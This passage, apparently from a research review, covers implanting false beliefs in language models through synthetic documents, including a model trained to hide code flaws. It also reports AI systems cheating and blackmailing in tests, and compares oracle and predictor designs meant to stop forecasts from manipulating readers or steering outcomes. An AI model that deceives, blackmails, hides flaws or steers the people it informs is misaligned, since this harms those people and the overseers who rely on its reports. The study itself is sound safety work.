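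Suppose a model gives itself a 10 percent chance of being an untrustworthy system. It expects untrustworthy systems to cheat 90 percent of the time and trustworthy ones 5 percent. If it treats its own cheating as evidence, the chance that it is untrustworthy becomes:

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.67

If cheating is allowed and both kinds of system do it equally often, the chance stays at 10 percent. A neural network needn't carry out this calculation, but the calculation shows how a model can learn different things about itself from the same conduct. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which description of their intended behaviour they had read about beforehand.

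### How deep an implanted belief goes

If documents improve a model's conduct by changing what it believes, they might also damage its knowledge. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, and Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, deliberately implanted falsehoods in models. They had language models write tens of thousands of documents, such as articles and textbook chapters, that treated a false claim as true, and then trained a model on them. Wang and colleagues count a model as believing a claim if its behavior is consistent with that claim in a wide range of situations.

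Slocum and colleagues tested whether models that had learned false claims would use them in indirectly related tasks. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F, and the tasks included writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Models used most of the 24 false claims in this way. They usually kept the more plausible beliefs even after a warning that they had just learned something false, or after four rounds of argument with another model. Longer reasoning made little difference, and a model that began by accepting a claim rarely rejected it partway through.

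Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were less firmly established. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used this law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text about it. Wang and colleagues found a similar inconsistency in a model they had instructed to hide security flaws in code. They taught it that human reviewers ignore any code below a certain kind of comment. The model identified this claim as false when asked to consider it carefully, but sometimes added the comment anyway. A claim can therefore influence what a model does even if the model rejects it when asked to examine it.

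Slocum and colleagues also looked for signs of belief in the models' internal activity. A simple classifier, trained to separate true statements from false ones, labelled most of the implanted claims as true. Classifiers trained to detect implanted falsehoods caught most of them but missed the most plausible ones.

### What else the documents change

Training on synthetic documents usually reduces a model's general ability only a little. Wang and colleagues found that models kept roughly the same capabilities after learning false instructions for making dangerous substances. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, favourable documents lowered the average score on seven capability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points. One of the largest drops was on a test of everyday physical reasoning, where the score fell from 66 to 55 percent when the documents were included throughout pretraining. The researchers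 couldn't afford to repeat the training, so some of these losses may be due to chance. Hu and colleagues' models also wrote correct code less often after training on the synthetic documents.

Average scores can miss more specific damage. Slocum and colleagues taught a model a false, favorable account of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, and the model then mentioned the drug when asked about careers in healthcare policy. Mixing in ordinary web text and putting a special tag at the start of each synthetic document reduced these irrelevant mentions but didn't eliminate them. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that training on a narrow subject biases a model's internal activity so strongly that researchers can identify the subject from it.

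The Qwen researchers noticed that after learning one new claim, their model became more confident about other facts it hadn't learned, but no more accurate about them. This problem matters more for an assistant.

### Flattering text and accurate text

Training an assistant on text in which AI systems always behave well may therefore improve its conduct by teaching it something false. AI systems have cheated on tasks and resorted to blackmail in tests, and an assistant that didn't know this would be a poor judge of whether to trust another AI system's work. But accurate text about these failures may teach the assistant to repeat them. *Consider keeping your threat models private* warns that publishing descriptions of how AI could go wrong may make those outcomes more likely, because later models may train on the descriptions.

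The experiments suggest that accurate text is less dangerous than this implies. Tice and colleagues' best-behaved model was trained on ordinary web text, including discussion of misaligned AI. Many of the favourable documents also described an AI system considering a bad action, then rejecting it. A model can apparently be trained on descriptions of misconduct without becoming more likely to misbehave. The drawbacks of flattering text are less clear, because the seven capability tests didn't measure the models' beliefs about other AI systems.

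Defenders of favourable text can also reply that training a model on a description of itself can make the description true. The claim that Claude doesn't blackmail anyone, for example, may be false before Claude is trained on it and true afterwards. It would then be a fixed point, and the developer could choose it over a less attractive fixed point without deceiving the model. This reply doesn't extend to the claim that AI systems never blackmail anyone, because training a model doesn't change what earlier systems did.

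Anthropic's results only partly support this. After training on documents and stories about good conduct, the model still resorted to blackmail in 19 percent of test runs, so a claim that it never blackmailed anyone would have been false. The model must also take the description to be about itself. Kutasov and colleagues found that their models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and even Claude Opus 4.5 did so.

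A developer can avoid false claims by writing about how it wants Claude to behave, or by using stories that are plainly fiction. But a label may not stop a model from learning fiction as fact. Slocum and colleagues put a notice on every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notices weakened belief in the most absurd claims but had little or no effect on belief in plausible ones. The implanted beliefs disappeared only when the researchers trained the model on conversations in which it was instructed to pretend the claims were true.

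Wang and colleagues worry that models that come to expect people to alter their beliefs may also stop trusting true statements. They recommend that developers tell a widely used model that some of its beliefs were implanted in training, even if they don't reveal which ones. Telling the model might not make the training much less effective, since Slocum and colleagues found that teaching models about the technique didn't weaken the implanted beliefs.

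## Designs that let a predictor inform without steering

A developer who trains an assistant on favourable descriptions of itself deliberately chooses a self-fulfilling prediction. But people who consult a forecaster usually want an answer that the forecaster did not choose for its effects. Researchers have proposed several designs meant to provide such answers.

The bank with three depositors is a good test case because public forecasts of a 0, 50 or 100 percent chance of failure would each come true. Suppose the bank has a 10 percent chance of failing if nobody publishes a forecast.

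### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

An **oracle** is a system that does nothing except answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assumed the worst about such a system. In their model, it is arbitrarily intelligent and seeks the highest reward, and at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it, which gives it the maximum reward. An ordinary oracle would give that answer. Their **counterfactual oracle** earns a reward only when nobody reads what it wrote:

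1. Someone asks about a quantity F, such as a company's future profit, and the oracle produces an answer o.
2. With a small probability, a random "erasure" hides the answer from everyone.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, an automatic system waits until F is known and scores the answer.

The reward is:

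R = I · S(F, o)

I is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule. Such rules fail when a report affects the outcome, which an erased report can't do. The oracle therefore does best by reporting its expected value of F if nobody reads the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design as two linked worlds and shows that the world where people read the answer doesn't affect the reward.

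The guarantee holds only if the oracle can't manipulate the automatic system and the system can check the answer after an erasure. If doctors ask whether a treatment works, for example, they must still try it when an erasure hides the answer. Nobody may then ask a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle would be predicting a world in which people act on the second one's answer. The oracle also learns slowly, because it learns only from the answers that erasures hide, which might be one in a hundred.

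Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 percent of the forecast. For a company that would have earned 6, the network learned to forecast 6, and if people saw that forecast, the company earned 7.8. The only public forecast that would have come true was 10.5. The network's error fell to zero for forecasts that nobody saw, but not for the ones people read.

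The same gap appears in the bank example. The oracle announces a 10 percent chance of failure, and when the depositors hear this, the chance drops to 2.8 percent. Heitzig (2026) objects in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that anyone who reads such an answer already knows that its premise is false. Armstrong had conceded much of this in *Contest*, a 2019 post offering prizes for good questions to ask an oracle, where he wrote that the answer may be "about another world, that we don't inhabit".

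The objection matters less for warnings. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out, people who ask about future risks want to use the predictions to keep them from coming true. City officials who ask how many people a flood will kill want to know what will happen if they take no action. The paper also moves the erasure into the imagined world that the system uses for planning, so no real answer has to be erased.

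Armstrong's post shows how to get advice from an oracle indirectly. Suppose a donor must choose among a million research projects. The donor commits that, if the oracle's answer is erased before anyone reads it, they will fund two random projects for a year and then compare them. The oracle predicts which project would most consistently beat a random rival.

More ambitious questions are riskier. One reader suggested asking the oracle to predict the most useful message its user would write to themselves a week from now if the oracle's answer stayed hidden. The message could contain anything from scientific papers to the locations of disasters. But a hostile AI system could have written it, as with the document from next year in Hubinger and colleagues' example. People could relay a message back from decades ahead by asking a chain of such questions. They could break the chain by not using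 oracles for a week whenever an erasure hides a one-week answer, but this wouldn't stop a message from just one week ahead.

According to *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, training makes counterfactual oracles safer only to the degree that it makes them ignore the consequences of their answers, which depends partly on how the model represents the counterfactual internally. The counterfactuals that people have some idea how to implement are also less safe than some that people don't know how to implement.

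Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, picks its answer from a short list of harmless ones. Its answers are about the real world, and it can make an unlikely outcome likely by naming it, for instance by naming a share that investors then buy. The short list limits the damage, but the oracle can still choose among self-fulfilling answers.

### Forecasts for every action

A forecast usually affects events through what its reader does next, so the reader could ask what would happen under each available action and then choose one. But the predictor can still gain by lying about one action to steer the reader toward another. Suppose treatment A cures 50 percent of patients, treatment B cures 25 percent, and a doctor gives whichever has the better forecast. The predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result. If the predictor is honest,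 the doctor gives A, and the predictor's expected score is −0.69. If it says that A cures only 20 percent but is honest about B, the doctor gives B, and the predictor's expected score rises to −0.56 because B's results are easier to predict. The lie goes undetected because nobody tries A.

Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that if the reader always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can make a single predictor reliably honest. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) illustrates the danger with an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 percent. One type of patient has a 90 percent risk without extra care and a 20 percent risk with it. A predictor that makes a single forecast gets its best score by saying exactly 70 percent, so these patients get no extra care and most of them die. Asking for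 two forecasts, one with extra care and one without, doesn't help. The predictor does best by saying 90 percent without extra care and even more with it, because a death with a 90 percent chance is easier to predict than one with a 20 percent chance.

Hudson discusses two earlier remedies. In the first, the reader sometimes chooses at random among all the actions, and so must be willing to take terrible ones. The second is to reward the predictor according to how good the outcome is, but this requires the reader to put a value on outcomes, which is hard to do well.

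Hudson's own remedy is to make two or more predictors compete. With two, the first one's score is:

score₁ = s(p₁, q) − s(p₂, q)

Two predictors each forecast the results of every action the reader could take. For each action, the reader believes the more favourable forecast, and then takes the action that looks best. The first predictor's score is s(p₁, q) − s(p₂, q), where p₁ and p₂ are the two forecasts for the action taken, q is the true distribution of results, and s is an ordinary proper scoring rule. The second predictor's score is the negative of this, so the game is zero-sum. If an action has predictable results, both ordinary scores rise equally and the difference stays the same.

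Suppose one predictor reports that treatment A cures 20 percent of patients and the other honestly reports 50 percent. The doctor believes the higher figure and gives A, and the dishonest predictor loses 0.22 points to its rival. If both report 20 percent, the doctor gives B and the predictors tie. But either could then gain 0.22 points by reporting honestly, so the shared lie is unstable. A predictor that exaggerates by reporting that B cures 60 percent gets the doctor to choose B, but loses 0.25 points.

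Hudson's main theorem is that if all the predictors know the true probabilities, then in every Nash equilibrium the reader takes the action they truly prefer and every forecast for that action is honest. Forecasts for rejected actions can be wrong, but not by too much, because a rival could gain from a large error by getting the reader to take that action. Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this honesty, so it is unlikely to arise by accident. The reader can handle a long list of actions by repeatedly comparing one half with the other, which takes about 20 comparisons for a million actions.

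Hudson tested the idea in a toy world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A simulated user favoured actions with good forecasts, and during training Hudson deliberately rewarded models for influencing the user's choice. Models trained with the ordinary score became the most accurate about the actions the user took. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. With the zero-sum score, accuracy rose on both measures and the user's results kept improving. Another experiment started with models that had already learned to manipulate the user. Zero-sum training between two slightly different forecasts from the same model removed this behaviour faster and more completely than ending the reward for it. These differences were statistically significant, but the user was a simple formula,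 so it is unclear how well the method would work with people.

The main weakness of this design is that it assumes the predictors have equal knowledge. In *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, Hudson considers a predictor that knows nothing and calls every outcome equally likely. Its ordinary score is the same whatever the reader does, so it no longer cancels what a rival gains by steering. Suppose the doctor averages the two forecasts, which Hudson proves also works when both predictors are equally informed. The ignorant predictor says 50 percent for both treatments. If the informed predictor is honest, the doctor gives A and the two predictors tie. If the informed predictor instead says that A cures 20 percent, the averages are 35 percent for A and 37.5 percent for B, so the doctor gives B and the informed predictor wins by 0.13 points.

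Two copies of one model would know the same things. But if each copy assumes the other will give the same answer it does, it expects a score of zero for any answer and has no reason to be honest. The method works only if each copy treats the other's answer as fixed, and Hudson regards ensuring this as an open problem. Hudson also searched for a long time for a rule that works when predictors have private information, and now doubts that one exists.

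Caspar Oesterheld suggested a simpler arrangement in the comments on *Conditional prediction with zero sum training solves self*. One predictor recommends an action and is rewarded more for better outcomes, while another forecasts the result of that action under an ordinary scoring rule. This works even if the two predictors know different things, but the reader has to rate the outcome. Hudson's method avoids such ratings, but the reader must compare forecasts that cover enormous numbers of possible outcomes, and Oesterheld worries that predictors would look for actions whose forecasts merely look good to people.

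### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The counterfactual oracle and the competing predictors may both have the goal of scoring well, and their designs only ensure that steering doesn't raise the score. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose Scientist AI, a system they hope to train so that it never acquires such a goal. It has a Predictor that estimates probabilities and an outer program, the Scaffold, that decides what to release.

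If the Flat Earth Society's website states that the Earth is accelerating upwards, the proposal's training data records only that the website stated this in 2025. Only direct measurements, proven statements and the results of computations count as plain facts. When the Predictor explains why someone claimed x, it must also consider that x may be true. People can later ask it whether x is true, and the answer may differ from what a person would say about x. An ordinary language model may act out a story about a scheming AI system, but the Predictor would treat the story as something an author wrote.

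This depends on "x is true" keeping its ordinary meaning inside the Predictor, even in subjects where the data consist almost entirely of claims. Bengio and colleagues expect this because a single fact can explain many people's statements, but they present it as an assumption to test. They also list requirements for the labelling program but don't provide one.

Training then moves the Predictor towards the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives for a fixed dataset:

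Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

P₀ is a broad prior over explanations of the world, and Dₙ is the dataset of n records. Bengio and colleagues call these probabilities honest because no preference about the future affects them, although they can still be wrong.

Training must also be consequence-invariant, which rules out reinforcement learning on real outcomes and choosing among saved versions by their errors after release. This kind of outer selection loop led Krueger and colleagues' small learners to alter their own data. Outcomes that people observe later may enter a new dataset for a new Predictor, but only as ordinary records.

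The paper gives a mathematical version of this condition. Suppose a number moves up or down at each step, and a Predictor's announcements can nudge it either way. If rising and falling were equally likely beforehand, a consequence-invariant Predictor can't pull the number towards +5 from every starting point, because any pull towards +5 on one side of 0 comes with an equal pull towards −5 on the other. The condition still allows a pull towards 0, because swapping up and down leaves 0 where it is.

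Announcements still affect the world, and the Predictor is supposed to foresee how. It treats each announcement as an intervention, as in Ortega and colleagues' repair for models that mistake their own actions for evidence. For the bank, it estimates the chance of failure after every possible announcement q. An announcement is self-consistent if it is a fixed point:

q = Q(y | x, do(announce q))

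Q is the Predictor's estimate of the probability of y, which here is the bank failing. The self-consistent answers are 0, 50 and 100 percent. The Scaffold, not the Predictor, chooses among them by written rules, such as preferring the answer with the lowest predicted probability of harm. Under that rule, it would announce 0 percent. An agent that followed fixed-point decision theory and wanted the bank to survive would do the same, but the Scaffold's preference is in a program that people can read and audit. If no answer is self-consistent, the Scaffold can release the one with the smallest mismatch.

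The Scaffold also has a guardrail. The Predictor estimates the log-odds of a specified harm, ln[p / (1 − p)] for probability p, both if the Scaffold releases an answer and if it doesn't. The Scaffold withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by at least a set threshold. For example, raising the probability of harm from 1 to 2 percent raises the log-odds by 0.70.

### What the safety bound covers

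Training might still produce a bad Predictor by accident, perhaps one containing a planner that nobody intended. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if its answers, even behind the guardrail, would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering. Their main theorem is:

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Both factors depend on sorting all possible Predictors into narrow bands by training loss, which measures how far their predictions are from the honest probabilities. **R_shell** is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are still random. **C_bad** is an upper limit on the factor by which training can multiply that fraction within a band. If at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in every band, and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand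 times as common, the chance of getting one is at most one in a million. The proof is short because a limit that holds in every band also holds for the average over the bands.

The theorem doesn't show that either factor is small. Bengio and colleagues use the example of a Predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's messages to suggest why R_shell might be small. Seriously harming 100 healthy users might take 100 wrongly approved messages to each. If 1 percent of the Predictors in a band would make any given one of these 10,000 errors, and the errors were independent, the fraction that would make all of them would be 10^−20,000.

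Bengio and colleagues call the figure illustrative and note that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure is small almost entirely because it treats the errors as independent. If 1 percent of the Predictors shared the same blind spot, such as failing to notice slow manipulation, that 1 percent would make all 10,000 errors, and R_shell would be at least 0.01. They acknowledge that their argument for rarity can fail if harmful errors follow patterns along which Predictors with similar losses commonly vary.

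The paper argues that C_bad should be small because no training signal points towards dangerous Predictors. Such Predictors could still become more common by accident if training favours a property that happens to correlate with danger. Neither C_bad nor R_shell can be calculated in practice. Testers could refute a claim that R_shell is small by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but a failed search wouldn't prove the claim. The paper also gives a weaker result, about the limit of training, that doesn't assume C_bad is small. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches the honest probabilities, and the system is safe if the guardrail works well with those.

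Bengio and colleagues make the substantial assumption that it does. The data may contain too little information about a hazard for even an honest Predictor to recognise it. A thousand answers that each pass the guardrail might also do serious harm together. The theorem doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes, misuse, or a rigged prior or dataset. It also doesn't cover groups of interacting Predictors or agents that people build around a Predictor, so it gives no protection against officials who search a Predictor's forecasts for the policy that produces the most smiling faces.

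### Reporting a set of probabilities

The Scaffold's rules for choosing among self-consistent answers can express a preference about the future, and Heitzig wants a rule that doesn't. On this view, the problem is that the oracle can choose which influence to have, not that it has influence at all, since people consult an oracle in order to act on what it tells them.

In Heitzig's example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer. If the oracle says nothing, the chance is 0.4. Announcing 0.1 reduces funding and effort until the chance is 0.1, while announcing 0.9 raises it to 0.9. An announcement of 0.8 would also come true, but 0.8 is a repelling fixed point, so announcing a slightly different number would push the chance even further from 0.8 than that number. The oracle's choice of number therefore affects whether the company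 succeeds, although the founder asked only for a prediction.

The oracle could instead report a set of probabilities, and require only that the chance that results from announcing the set lies inside it. But the set containing only 0.1 meets this requirement, and so does the set containing only 0.9, so the oracle would still have to choose. Readers may also narrow a set down and act on the part they find most convincing. Heitzig therefore requires a set C to satisfy:

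C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

C′ is any part of the set, including the empty part, which stands for no answer. f(C′) is the chance of success if people act as though C′ were the whole answer. The set contains the chance that results from each part readers might settle on, and nothing else.

Several sets can meet this condition, but a theorem by Knaster and Tarski guarantees that one of them lies inside all the others. The oracle reports that one. In the founder's case, a program can find it by starting from silence:

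1. Silence leads to a chance of 0.40, so 0.40 goes into the set.
2. Announcing 0.40 leads to 0.31, so that goes in too.
3. Announcing 0.31 leads to 0.23, and announcing 0.31 and 0.40 together leads to 0.27, so both of these go in.
4. The program continues in this way until the set stops growing.

It ends with every value from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered values up to 0.40. It never reaches 0.8 or 0.9, because reactions that start from 0.40 drift down towards 0.10.

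Once the reactions are known, the rule picks out exactly one set, so the system has no choice left that would let it favour a future that is easier to predict. The rule also treats success and failure symmetrically. If announcements don't affect the outcome, as with Halley's comet, the set reduces to a single ordinary forecast.

### How useful a wide answer is

Heitzig also has a simpler version that reports an unbroken interval. It assumes that the outcome rises smoothly with the forecast, or at least never falls, and that the reaction to a range always lies within the span of reactions to the single numbers in it. The interval then runs from the outcome when no forecast is given to the fixed point that someone would reach by asking repeatedly. For the bank, this gives 0 to 10 percent, which would be quite informative.

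The founder gets less from her answer. Heitzig supplies a formula for how she and her investors react, in which a wide range unsettles them and pulls the result towards 40 percent. It gives these chances of success:

| Announcement | Resulting chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| 10 percent | 10% |
| 90 percent | 90% |
| The smallest set: 10 to 26 percent, and scattered values up to 40 | 22% |
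| 10 to 90 percent | 41% |

The smallest set is a correct answer, but hearing it cuts her chance of success almost in half compared with hearing nothing. The last row shows a variant that Heitzig calls even-handed, which must include every number that would come true if announced on its own. Hearing this set leaves her chance almost unchanged. She also learns from it that her prospects depend heavily on what people expect, which she couldn't learn from a single number. She could then decide to spend the next month persuading investors.

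A rule without preferences can also let a bad outcome happen. Suppose a weaker bank with three depositors has a 60 percent chance of failing if nobody publishes a forecast. The interval is then 60 to 100 percent, and announcing it makes failure at least 65 percent likely under Heitzig's assumptions. A forecast of 0 percent would also have come true, and it would have saved the bank. Bengio and colleagues' Scaffold could make that forecast, because its rules may prefer the less harmful answer. An openly stated preference seems better than neutrality when almost everyone agrees about which outcome is bad, as with a bank failure. Heitzig's rule is more attractive when people disagree about which outcome is bad, or can't define the harm precisely enough to program it.

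Heitzig presents the rule as a possible addition to the Scaffold. One network would estimate the reactions and be scored only on accuracy, while a fixed search would compute the set. But like an agent that follows fixed-point decision theory, the network gets no data on what other announcements would have caused, and mistakes about them change the answer. If the network estimated that silence would give the first bank a 60 percent chance of failing, when the true chance was 10 percent, the oracle would report 60 to 100 percent. Heitzig lists estimating these reactions as an open question.

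| Design | Where the goal sits | Who chooses among self-fulfilling answers | What people give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | In a reward that counts only erased answers | Nobody, since an answer that nobody reads can't fulfil itself | Accuracy about the world in which they read the answer |
| Joint scoring rules | In the reader's preferences; the predictors aim only to beat each other | The reader, by choosing an action | Reliable forecasts for rejected actions, and all guarantees if the predictors' knowledge differs |
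| Scientist AI | In the Scaffold's written rules and its definition of harm | The Scaffold | Answers that the guardrail withholds, and training on real outcomes |
| Set-valued oracle | In no preference about outcomes, only a rule for computing the set | Nobody at the time of the answer; the designers fix the rule beforehand | Precision, and sometimes a better outcome that a single number would have brought about |
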